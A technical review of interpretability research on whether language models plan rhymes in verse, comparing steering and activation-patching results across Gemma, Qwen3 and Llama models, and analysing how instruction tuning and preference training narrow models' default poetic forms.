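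Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller Google model. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes. But its features for "habit" affected the text only when the model was about to write the last word, so a good rhyme is not evidence of a plan.

### Steering 23 open models

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested for planning in many more models with a simpler method that doesn't need a transcoder. It studied 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 series. All but one came in pairs, a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

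The researchers chose ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night" or with "king", and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to compute the steering directions and the other 20 for testing. Each model completed each test line 50 times, producing 1,000 second lines per family.

To steer from one rhyme family to another, they computed

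s = m × (x̄₂ − x̄₁)

x̄₁ is the model's average activation at one layer and one token over the 85 lines that end in the original rhyme, and x̄₂ is the same average for the target rhyme. The multiplier m is 1.5. The paper's formula shows sums, but its text describes averages. Averaging over many lines should mostly cancel differences in subject and leave the difference in rhyme.

Suppose the activations at a token were only two numbers. If the average for "-ing" lines is (4, 1) and the average for "-ight" lines is (2, 5), the difference is (−2, 4), and multiplying by 1.5 gives (−3, 6). Adding this to a new "-ing" line with activations of (5, 2) produces (2, 8). Maar and colleagues found that adding more than the measured difference gave more consistent results, and suggest that it compensates for errors in the estimate.

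They added the direction at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. For each model and pair of rhymes, they reported the layer and position that worked best, which could make the results look slightly better than if they had chosen the location in advance.

In one example, the first line ends in "a bird's wing". Gemma 2 9B followed it with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

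Steering at the last word worked in every model. Most models produced the target rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct rhyme without steering. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which had rhymed least reliably without steering.

This result alone doesn't prove that the models plan. Steering "wing" toward "-ight" may make the model process the first line as though it ended in "light". A model that improvises would then also end its second line with an "-ight" rhyme, because it would use the altered information when it chose the last word. To rule this out, the researchers had to show that steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

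### Writing the last word again

To test whether a model plans a line around its rhyme, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. For example, Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" after a line ending in "brick". In the test, it gets only "And stood for years, enduring every", with nothing to indicate that the missing word should rhyme with "brick". If the model built the original line toward an "-ick" rhyme, the new word should rhyme with "brick" more often than it would by chance.

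The words leading up to a rhyme can help make it likely. When the researchers steered the model toward "-ain", it favored ending this line with "sun and rain". "Enduring sun and" makes "rain" a likely next word even for a reader who hasn't seen the first line.

In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often the new words fell into the other nine families. When they repeated the test on steered lines, the new words matched the target rhyme about as often as they had matched the original rhyme without steering. Steering had therefore changed how the models built the line as well as how they ended it.

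The subject of a couplet could explain some of this. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, and if the second line is too, words such as "light" become likely without any planning. The steered lines are better evidence because the first line, and so its subject, stays the same. But lines that end in "-ight" often share a subject, and the steering direction may represent some of that subject as well as the sound. For some rhyme families, Maar and colleagues reduced this risk by using the same number of training lines for each of 17 rhyme words.

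A similar experiment on questions largely avoids the problem. The researchers intervened at the end of the question to steer models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, this also shifted the choice between "an" and "a", which depends on the first sound of the noun that follows, not on its topic.

The plan can take effect early or late in a line. When Maar and colleagues steered one couplet toward "-ight", the most likely word after the opening "Now" changed from "it" to "all". In Gemma 2 9B, however, the heads that carry the rhyme usually affected the choice of words only toward the end of the line. The rhyme may therefore have little effect on the first half of a line.

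Most of the models seem to have prepared a sound more than a particular word, which would be enough to follow a rhyme scheme. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B toward either "night" or "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. Steering changed the chance of a given word by at most 20% in the 9B model and 50% in the 27B model, less than it changed the chance of a rhyme family. The experiment used only a few training lines and one test line, so it is weak evidence about how the models differ from Claude 3.5 Haiku.

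### Size and instruction tuning

Larger models generally rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more reliably than their base versions. The measures of planning followed the same pattern. Steering generally had a greater effect on larger models' predictions for the words in the middle of the line, but the effect did not begin much earlier than in smaller models.

Larger models did not always rhyme better than smaller ones from other families. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B, which has eight times as many parameters. Gemma's tokenizer may help, because it has a larger vocabulary and keeps more rhyme words whole. But models of different sizes in the same family share a tokenizer, as do base and tuned versions, so tokenization can't explain the effects of size or tuning within a family.

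The comparison between base and tuned models is also unusually fair because every model received the same prompt, "A rhyming couplet:" followed by a first line. This prompt suits base models, since they only have to continue a poem.

Better planning scores may partly reflect better rhyming. A model that often fails to rhyme will also tend to score poorly when it has to rewrite the last word, however well it plans. When Maar and colleagues considered only cases where the models rhymed reliably, the measures were less closely related, and planning earlier did not necessarily produce better rhymes. Some models wrote the rhyme word before the line would naturally end.

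Nainani and colleagues found a related difference in computer programming. They identified 24 tasks on which they could tell whether the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B was planning or improvising. The base version solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model improvised, but only seven of the 13 on which the tuned model planned. The base model could not have scored higher than the tuned model, because the researchers had chosen tasks that the tuned model could solve, but that doesn't explain why all six of the base model's failures were on tasks that involved planning.

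Inspecting the base model's internals showed that it often did plan, sometimes toward the wrong token. In one task, it prepared both the correct next step in a formula and an incorrect one. Suppressing the incorrect step led it to write the right formula. The paper concludes that instruction tuning improves planning that the base model can already do, possibly by helping it choose between competing targets.

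### The line break in Gemma

Steering at the line break worked well only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both their base and tuned versions, and was slightly less effective in these models than steering at the last word. These results are harder to attribute to a changed reading of the first line, because steering at the line break leaves that line's last word unchanged. But they cover a small minority of the 23 models, and Jacopin found no plan at the line break in four other small open models.

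Maar and colleagues also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it tended to be active at the line break after the first line but not after the second. The sound is equally recent in both places, but the couplet still needs a rhyme only after the first line. The model was not being steered, so this suggests that it normally prepares the rhyme where it will be useful. In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature was active on the rhyming words but not at the line break, which fits the failure of steering there.

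Even in Gemma, this information can come from the first line's last word as well as from the line break. When the researchers blocked either source while Gemma 3 27B wrote the second line, it still planned well. It failed to rhyme reliably only when they blocked both. It did best at supplying the last word again when it could use both, so each seems to contribute.

The researchers traced how the prepared rhyme affects later words in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They steered the model at the line break and found two attention heads that attended to the last word of the first line and to the line break throughout the second line. They then ran the model without steering and replaced only the outputs of those two heads with their values from the steered run.

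The table shows results for four couplets at a point where the steered and unsteered lines diverge. Each score is the model's logit, or raw score, for the steered version's next token minus its logit for the unsteered version's, so a positive score favors the steered version.

| First line ends in | Endings the model chooses between (original / steered) | No steering | Two heads changed | Full steering | Effect recovered |
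|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brick | trick / rain | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| pain | vain / sick | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| wing | sing / light | −14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| height | night / sing | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

A difference in logits is the natural logarithm of the odds between two tokens. In the "brick" couplet, the choice is between "every", which leads to "trick", and "sun", which leads to "rain". Without steering, the model favored "every" by about 13 to 1. Full steering made it favor "sun" by about 240 to 1, and changing the two heads alone made it favor "sun" by about 100 to 1. Full steering shifted the difference in logits by 8.08 toward "sun", and changing the two heads alone shifted it by 7.21, or 89% as much.

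In the last couplet, the heads recovered 66% of the effect, but the model still favored the original version by about 3 to 1. Other parts of the model must also carry some information about the rhyme. The four examples come from places where steering had a large effect, so the heads may matter less elsewhere. Maar and colleagues leave open whether other models have similar heads.

Most of these experiments on verse used couplets, and Jacopin used four-line poems. None tested an uncommon scheme such as ABBA, where the model would have to prepare a rhyme for one earlier line even though the habitual form would rhyme with a different one.

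## Whether the instruction or the habit sets the planned rhyme

The second line of a couplet has only one earlier line to rhyme with, but the third line of a quatrain whose first two lines end in "night" and "stone" could rhyme with either. Whether the instruction controls that choice depends partly on how models plan, and three studies published between April and September 2026 seem to disagree on how they do. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen3 models choose a rhyme in advance but seldom build the line around it. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that used a rhyme prepared at the line break. Jacopin found no such plan in four smaller models.

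### Planning where the default is wrong

The clearest link between planning and habit comes from a task that doesn't involve verse. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and recorded whether the next word was "a" or "an". The intended noun took "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. "A" is much more common in English, so it works as a default. The two smallest models always chose "a". Larger models got "an" right more often, and the 14B model did so more than 80% of the time.

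The researchers then looked for features that represented the planned noun at the word "is", before the model had written the article. Setting these features to zero in examples the model answered correctly made "an" less likely where it was right, but hardly changed the probability of "a". Multiplying the features by five in examples the model got wrong made "an" much more likely, and again hardly changed the probability of "a". Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning features matter more when the correct output goes against the model's prior.

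The models had roughly as many planning features before "a" as before "an", so they didn't plan only for rare articles. But removing those features made no difference where the default was already right.

If verse works the same way, removing a prepared rhyme should damage ABBA stanzas much more than ABAB ones, because habit would produce ABAB anyway. In that case, a stanza in the default form could come from a correct plan that was too weak, not only from a plan for the default form. The 4B and 8B models seem to have failed this way, since they had far fewer planning features active when they wrote "a" instead of "an" than when they got "an" right.

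The comparison with verse is limited because an article comes just before its noun, while a rhyme comes at the end of a whole line. The prompts also contained no instruction that conflicted with a habit, since "an" was correct because of the noun that followed and not because of an instruction.

In a related test, Hanna and Ameisen asked models to complete sentences about animals, such as one in which there were five dogs and four went away. The next words should be "is 1". The smallest models could do the subtraction but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". When the researchers supplied the wrong verb, small models still nearly always gave the correct number, while the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to agree with the verb.

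Larger models were therefore more likely to give a wrong answer that fit the words already written. Similarly, if the third line of an ABBA stanza begins in a way that leads naturally to "white", a larger model might end it with "white" even though it had planned a rhyme for "stone".

### Choosing a rhyme without building the line

Hanna and Ameisen also had the models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if words that share only a vowel count as rhymes. The researchers traced how each model had produced the rhyme in up to 100 of its successful couplets.

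The larger models showed little sign of planning when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the last few words of a line of poetry became active. These features caused the model to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark a line ending, and to copy the rhyme sound from there. In one couplet, the first line ended in "stayed", and the copied "-ayed" sound led the model to write "laid".

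Interventions supported this account. When, early in the second line, the researchers strengthened the features for an approaching line ending, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. Sometimes a model kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". In couplets that had all rhymed before, suppressing the same features cut the rhyme rate below 20% in all but the smallest model.

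To test for planning, the researchers suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Given how often they normally rhymed, this is good evidence of forward planning. The intervention also changed the middle of the next line more than random sampling did.

But the new words in the middle did not clearly make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and altered second lines, then had the models supply it while they still steered them toward the new rhyme. The models produced that rhyme about equally often with both versions. The 8B and 14B models produced it slightly more often with the altered line, but the researchers found no strong evidence of backward planning.

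This appears to contradict Maar and colleagues, who ran a similar test and got above-chance results in all 23 models. Some of those were Qwen3 models, so a difference between model families can't fully explain the disagreement.

The two tests measure different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so the model had strong information about which rhyme to use. If that steering usually either determined the last word or failed completely, a small effect from the words before it would be hard to detect. Hanna and Ameisen's automatic search for rhyme features also missed many, which may have weakened the steering.

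The first test, however, is easy to pass. A line can beat chance even if its wording makes the right rhyme only a little more likely, and the line's subject may account for some of that increase. Together, the results suggest that a line's words often slightly favor the planned rhyme, but that the model could have ended the same line with a different rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found some planning over short distances. In a few of the 14B model's couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". They also used such features to steer models that were continuing fragments of children's stories. In the 14B model, about 10% of the continuations made sense, contained the target word, and had wording that prepared for it, such as "had a recurring dream". This is consistent with Maar and colleagues' finding that the attention heads they traced in Gemma 2 9B mostly affected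 words near the end of the line.

Because the model searches for a rhyme late, it may fail at an uncommon scheme by attending to the wrong line ending. In a couplet, there is only one earlier ending to attend to. By the third line of a quatrain there are two, and both should activate the features that mark a line ending. The instruction would have to direct attention to the second line's ending, "stone", for ABBA and to the first line's, "night", for ABAB. A habit of writing ABAB could largely be a habit of attending two lines back. Nobody appears to have tested this.

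### How the picture changes with model size

Ma and Rui studied models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They first checked whether probes could predict the coming rhyme better from the line break than from the first token of the next line. In Gemma 3, probes did better at the line break at every model size, and the advantage grew from 11 percentage points at 1B to 38 at 27B. In the other families, models up to 8B showed no clear advantage, but the largest model did. In ordinary prose, probes predicting the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

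To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui patched in the state from a couplet with a different rhyme, either at the last word of the first line or at the line break. The table shows how often the models wrote the other couplet's rhyme when they patched every layer.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
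| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Each figure comes from 100 completions of only five pairs of prompts, so small differences mean little. In Qwen3, the effect of the last word grew steadily with model size, while in the other two families it was already strong at 3B or 4B and changed little in larger models. Part of the early growth probably reflects better rhyming.

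The line break had no effect on the rhyme in Gemma 3 12B and a large one in Gemma 3 27B. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in the 27B model, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, its influence fell and the line break's rose, peaking at 63% in layer 33. The test used few prompt pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. A larger steering experiment showed the same shift, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the line break.

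Most of the transfer depended on five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Ma and Rui worked out what these heads would copy to the line break if only the last word's state came from the other couplet. They inserted just those outputs into the original run, and the model switched rhymes 57% of the time. Patching only one to three of the heads had almost no effect, so the heads seem to work together.

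Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B encoded the coming rhyme at the line break but did not use it there, so a study of ABBA would need more than a probe. Even if a probe found a rhyme for "stone" at the end of the second line, the model might take its rhyme from somewhere else.

As with steering, a large effect at the last word doesn't prove that the model plans the line. Ma and Rui gave the models the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", but did not test whether the rest of the line led up to the new rhyme, so their results concern only forward planning.

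### The missing plan in small models

Jacopin looked for a plan in four base models with 0.6 billion to 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, the prompt ended at the line break before a poem's fourth line, and Jacopin strengthened a feature for a word such as "around" at that line break. In Gemma 2 2B, the new line started with "around" in 703 of 720 samples. When the line rhymed, it usually kept the poem's existing rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "out" fit that rhyme.

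Injecting "around" clearly affected the model's next word, but no later ones. But the features might have been the wrong kind. Jacopin chose features that directly promote particular words, and these may differ from the ones Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku by working backward from a finished rhyme.

Activation patching avoids this problem because nobody has to identify features. Jacopin wrote pairs of poems for Gemma 2 2B whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of line 3. Both poems followed AABB, so line 4 had to rhyme with that word. Jacopin then copied the model's state at the line break after line 3 from one poem into the other, at every layer, and let the model write line 4.

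The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 when Jacopin changed nothing. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the test was large enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%. The states at the two line breaks did differ, so they contained some information about the third line's last word, but the model didn't use it to choose the rhyme.

Jacopin describes the plan as "not recovered" rather than absent. In the patching test, the model could still attend to the original last word of line 3, so the result doesn't rule out planning that depends on that word. The result also applies to only one model, which rhymed with line 3 in less than a third of the unpatched samples. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on AABB poems, too rarely to be worth testing.

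### Size, family or method

The results at the line break are more consistent than the headline claims suggest. Using activation patching, Jacopin found no effect there in a small Gemma model, and Ma and Rui found essentially none in their small models. The same method produced a large effect in Gemma 3 27B, so the difference seems to come more from the models than from the method.

Size is part of the explanation, since the effect appeared only in the largest Gemma 3 model. But the model family must matter too, because Llama 3 70B is much larger and showed no effect, while Maar and colleagues could steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break. One possible reason is that Gemma's tokenizer separates a line break from the comma before it, while those of Qwen3 and Llama 3 join them into one token. Tokenization can't be the whole reason, because the smaller Gemma 3 models split the text the same way and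 still don't use the line break.

The method matters more for claims about backward planning, where Hanna and Ameisen used a different test from Maar and colleagues and reached a different answer. It also matters for studies based on transcoders, because Jacopin found that the size of the steering effect depended more on which transcoder supplied the features than on which model received them. In one comparison, Qwen3 0.6B responded more strongly than Qwen3 1.7B, though both effects were tiny. Some of the growth in planning features that Hanna and Ameisen report could therefore come from differences between the transcoders for each model size. But their finding that larger models choose "an" correctly more often doesn't depend on a transcoder.

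These studies suggest that larger models generally have better control of rhymes they find by looking back at earlier text. Some also prepare the rhyme at the line break, but there is much less evidence that they shape the whole line around it.

### Why couplets can't settle the question

In a couplet, habit and instruction call for the same rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen asked for "the next line of this rhyming couplet", and Ma and Rui put "A rhyming couplet" before the first line. A model that ignored these words but rhymed out of habit would plan the same rhyme. In the AABB poems that Jacopin used for patching, the last line also had to rhyme with the line just before it.

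The interventions did not create a conflict either. When Ma and Rui replaced "fright" with "fear", the model switched rhyme families but still wrote a couplet. So these experiments show that an intervention can change the sound of a planned rhyme, but not that an instruction can change which earlier line the model plans to rhyme with.

Jacopin's brief remark about the small base models is the closest result to a conflict between instruction and habit. The models rhymed up to 78% of the time on the best prompts, but only 1% to 26% of the time when Jacopin forced them toward rhyme words that were not their defaults. This suggests that a small model's ability to rhyme depends heavily on familiar words. It is weak evidence about rhyme schemes, because an unfamiliar rhyme word can appear in an ordinary couplet.

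A limited search of preprints found no study that measured a planned rhyme while changing the instructed scheme, for example from ABAB to ABBA. None of the four studies above used ABCB or asked for unrhymed verse. A direct test may exist outside that search, but the published evidence on planning doesn't show whether the instruction or the habit sets the planned rhyme.

### An experiment with two possible rhymes

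A researcher could test this directly by keeping the opening lines that end in "night" and "stone" fixed and changing only the instruction before them. The table shows which rhyme the model should prepare in each case and which rhyme each of two possible habits would lead it to prepare.

| Instruction | Correct rhyme for line 3 | ABAB habit | Couplet habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme named | Any or none | night | stone |
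| ABAB | night | night | stone |
| ABBA | stone | night | stone |
| ABCB | Neither | night | stone |
| No rhyme | Neither | night | stone |

Testing only the ABBA prompt would not show whether the instruction or a habit sets the planned rhyme. A model with a couplet habit would prepare a rhyme for "stone" anyway, and so would appear to follow the instruction. Testing all five prompts would reveal the habit, because the model would also prepare a rhyme for "stone" when asked for ABAB or given no scheme.

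The next step would be to probe for the planned rhyme family at the line break after "stone", before the model writes line 3. A probe trained only on couplets might learn to detect the most recent line ending and output "stone" every time. The training poems should therefore include several schemes, so that the next line doesn't always rhyme with the same earlier line. The test should also use many other pairs of opening lines, with each rhyme family first in half of them. Otherwise, a general bias toward words like "light" would look like an ABAB habit.

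Studies should measure both which rhyme leads and how far the instruction shifts the odds. Suppose a probe gives odds of 9 to 1 for the "night" family over the "stone" family when the prompt names no scheme. An instruction to write ABAB raises the odds to 27 to 1, and ABBA lowers them to 3 to 1. The odds differ by a factor of nine between the two schemes, but the model still plans for "night" in both cases. A study that reported only a significant difference between the instructions would leave this out.

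The researcher could then test what causes the plan. Labels such as ABAB and ABBA may split into different tokens, so it would help to use a second pair of instructions that differ by a single word:

- Make the third line rhyme with the first.
- Make the third line rhyme with the second.

The researcher would run the model once with each instruction, then copy the activations at the instruction's tokens from the second run into the first. If the planned rhyme changes from "night" to "stone", the instruction controls the plan. Patching one layer at a time would better show where the model reads the instruction, because copying every layer at once is nearly the same as changing the prompt.

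Two more patches would show whether the plan affects the poem. First, the researcher could keep the instruction and replace only the state at the line break. If line 3 then ends in "alone" instead of "white", that state sets the rhyme. Second, the researcher could change the instruction while holding the states at "night", "stone" and the line breaks at their original values. If line 3 still switches rhymes, the model must be using the instruction to choose the rhyme while writing the line.

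Gemma 3 27B would be a good place to start, because it already uses the line break in couplets. In models that don't, such as Qwen3 32B, the researcher should also patch the states at "night" and "stone" and block attention to each word in turn. As a control, the researcher could swap two instructions that mean the same thing, which should not change the rhyme. The test would need far more than five pairs of prompts to give precise rates, and the models would need to rhyme reliably enough for a switch to show.

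### Four possible results

Suppose the prompt asks for ABBA, and the model's habit is ABAB. The main possibilities are:

| Plan before line 3 | Line 3 rhymes with | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| stone | stone | The instruction sets the plan, and the model carries it out |
| stone | night | The instruction sets the plan, but the model loses it while writing |
| night | night | The habit sets the plan |
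| None found, and patching has no effect | Either | The model chooses the rhyme while writing the line |

The first result would be convincing only if the model also prepared the right rhyme for ABAB and neither rhyme for ABCB. Repeating the measurement before later stanzas would show whether the plan keeps following the instruction. A return to ABAB after several correct stanzas would be direct evidence of drift. If the plan stayed correct but more of the rhymes went wrong, the problem would be in carrying out the plan.

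The second result is plausible given how little backward planning Hanna and Ameisen found. It could happen in at least two ways. The wording of line 3 might make "white" a likely ending, or the model might attend to the wrong line ending just before the rhyme. The researcher could test which is more likely by giving the model line 3 alone, without its last word. If the model still tends to add "white", the wording was probably responsible. If it shows no preference for words that rhyme with "night", a late mistake in attention becomes more likely.

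The third result would resemble a failure on Memo Trap, in which a familiar ending outweighs an explicit request. But the model might also have misunderstood the notation. The researcher could check by asking it which earlier line the third line of an ABBA stanza should rhyme with. If it answers correctly, the researcher could then steer the plan toward "stone". A fluent line ending in "alone" would show that the model could write the requested stanza but had prepared the wrong rhyme.

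The fourth result seems most likely in small models. Even then, the instruction could still affect the choice at the end of the line. To find out, the researcher would have to see which earlier line ending the model attends to at that point, and whether blocking that attention removes the rhyme. If the model attends to "night" under both ABAB and ABBA, it is choosing the rhyme late, out of habit. If the attention changes with the instruction, the model can follow the scheme without preparing the rhyme in advance.

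The state at the line break could also favor "night" even though the finished line correctly rhymes with "stone". This would suggest that the model first planned its habitual rhyme and corrected it while writing the line. The finished poem would not show that habit had set the original plan.

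## What instruction tuning and preference training change

The chatbots that people ask for poems have all gone through post-training, so their habit of writing rhymed quatrains could come from that or from the text they first learned from. Some early observers suspected post-training. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) mentions that the editors of *I Am Code*, a 2023 book of AI poetry, thought newer, more heavily tuned models wrote worse poems. Davis's trouble getting blank verse from ChatGPT seemed to support this suspicion. But those reports are now dated, and the ChatGPT models that handled blank verse in Heuser's later tests had also gone through post-training.

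### A stronger instruction and a stronger habit

In ordinary web text, a phrase such as "rhymed ABBA" may be far from the verse it describes. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) notes that in human documents the nearest words usually predict what comes next better than words further back, and that base models are very sensitive to them. A couplet that a base model has just written can easily outweigh an instruction several lines above.

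Instruction tuning makes the distant words that name a poem's form more useful for prediction. If the training examples include poems on similar subjects in different forms, the model can predict the responses well only by using those words. Training therefore strengthens the link between the name and the form, though how much depends on the examples. A model tuned on a thousand sonnets and no ABBA quatrains would learn a lot about the word "sonnet" but little about the letters "ABBA".

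The same training can narrow what a model writes. If nine in ten training responses to "write a poem" are rhymed quatrains, the model learns to write rhymed quatrains nine times in ten, regardless of how common they were in the web text it was trained on.

These effects can occur together. In this invented example, post-training strengthens both:

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
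| Odds of ABAB over ABBA, no scheme named | 3 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Strength of an instruction to write ABBA | 2 | 20 |
| ABBA poems when the prompt asks for ABBA | 40% | 50% |

The model follows the instruction slightly more often, although its habit is nearly seven times as strong.

### From a slight preference to a nearly fixed form

The Bradley-Terry model, the standard model of raters' choices in preference training, gives each response a reward. The odds that a rater prefers one response to another are exp(first reward − second reward). If raters prefer rhymed quatrains to other verse 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the difference in reward is ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

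Training then tries to raise the average reward without moving too far from the starting model. It subtracts a penalty, which is a number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities have changed. The best trade-off is:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is a response, r is its reward, π₀ is the starting model's probability for it, and π\* is the best solution's probability for it. Z(x) rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. π\* is the best solution because the quantity that training maximizes equals β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and π\*. Training can change only the second term, which is zero when the trained model matches π\* and lowers the total otherwise.

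For any two responses, Z(x) cancels out:

new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap/β)

A 60% preference therefore multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. With β at 0.1, that is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58.

Suppose a model writes rhymed quatrains 60% of the time when the prompt specifies no form. When asked for ABBA, it writes ABBA 25% of the time and ABAB otherwise. The table shows the effect of a 60% preference in three cases.

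| | Raters like rhymed quatrains: share of poems with no form specified | Raters like ABAB and ignore the request: share of ABBA | Raters check the request: share of ABBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 25% | 25% |
| β = 1 | 69% | 18% | 33% |
| β = 0.5 | 77% | 13% | 43% |
| β = 0.2 | 92% | 4% | 72% |
| β = 0.1 | 99% | 0.6% | 95% |

Depending on whether raters check the rhyme scheme, a slight preference can either make a model use a common form almost every time or nearly eliminate its errors when asked for ABBA. The shifts should usually be smaller in practice, because training rarely reaches the exact optimum and rewards depend on much more than form.

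### Typicality bias

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favor familiar text in general, and they call this typicality bias. They model the reward as the response's real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, along with some noise. Putting that into the formula above gives:

π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

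If two poems are equally good, only the exponent γ changes their relative likelihood. With γ at 3, a poem that was twice as likely as the other becomes eight times as likely.

Zhang and colleagues estimated α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find the more probable one more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, both clearly above zero.

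This is good evidence that the bias exists, but weaker evidence of its size in poetry. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, so some of the apparent bias may reflect real differences in quality. The estimate also uses the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so we can't put 0.57 directly into the formula for γ.

The exponent applies to the probability of each poem, not to the total probability of a form. A model might write any of 50 rhymed poems with a probability of 1% each and any of 500 unrhymed poems with a probability of 0.1% each, so that half its output rhymes. With γ at 2, the rhymed share rises from 50% to 91%. Rhymed poems may well be more predictable, because each rhyme narrows the choice of a later word. If so, typicality bias could make a form the default even if it was not the most common one in the training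 text.

### The same model before and after tuning

Zhang and colleagues also tested Tülu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The model continued human-written poems, and the researchers scored diversity as 100% minus the average similarity in meaning between continuations.

Diversity fell by roughly half at each stage, from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after preference training. The larger drop in percentage points came before preference training, so typicality bias in raters' choices can't be the whole explanation, unless the instruction-tuning examples already contained that bias.

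Instruction tuning doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on example responses can make a model's output more or less varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. The drop in Tülu's diversity may therefore come from its particular examples.

The trained model can also still produce the other poems. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several continuations at once, each with an estimated probability, diversity stayed near 30% at every stage of training. Asking for the probabilities may not matter much. On a set of simple questions, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without probabilities worked about as well.

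These scores measure meaning, so a hundred ABAB quatrains about different things would look diverse. The poems that West and Potts collected allow a more direct test of form. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and tuned versions of it for four-line poems on everyday topics, without naming a rhyme scheme. The researchers didn't analyze rhyme, but they print 30 of the poems, 15 about coffee and 15 about sleep. Counting only exact rhymes gives these totals:

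| | AABB | ABAB | One rhyme sound throughout | One rhyming pair | No rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| First tuned version | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second tuned version | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tuned versions are Meta's own and Tülu 3, but the paper labels them inconsistently, so the table doesn't name them. Five of the base model's ten poems don't rhyme, while all the tuned versions' poems do. If tuning made no difference, the chance that all five unrhymed poems would come from the base model would be less than 1 in 500. One tuned version invented the word "knold" to rhyme with "unfold".

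This is the closest available comparison of the poetic forms that a base model and its tuned versions use by default, and it suggests that post-training causes the difference. But it covers only two topics, and the base model's instructions may have been worded differently. Better rhyming ability could also explain part of the difference, since Maar and colleagues found that tuned models complete couplets more reliably. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because most of the unrhymed poems don't look like failed attempts at rhyme.

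The tuned versions also differ from each other. One wrote almost only AABB, while the other used ABAB as often as AABB. Two developers can therefore start from the same base model and end up with different default rhyme schemes.

West and Potts also had people compare poems by these models on four topics. For every topic, raters judged the base model's poem the most original and a tuned model's poem the most pleasant. Their overall preference correlated moderately with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If raters find familiar rhymed verse pleasant, training could amplify that preference.

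### What the training text favors

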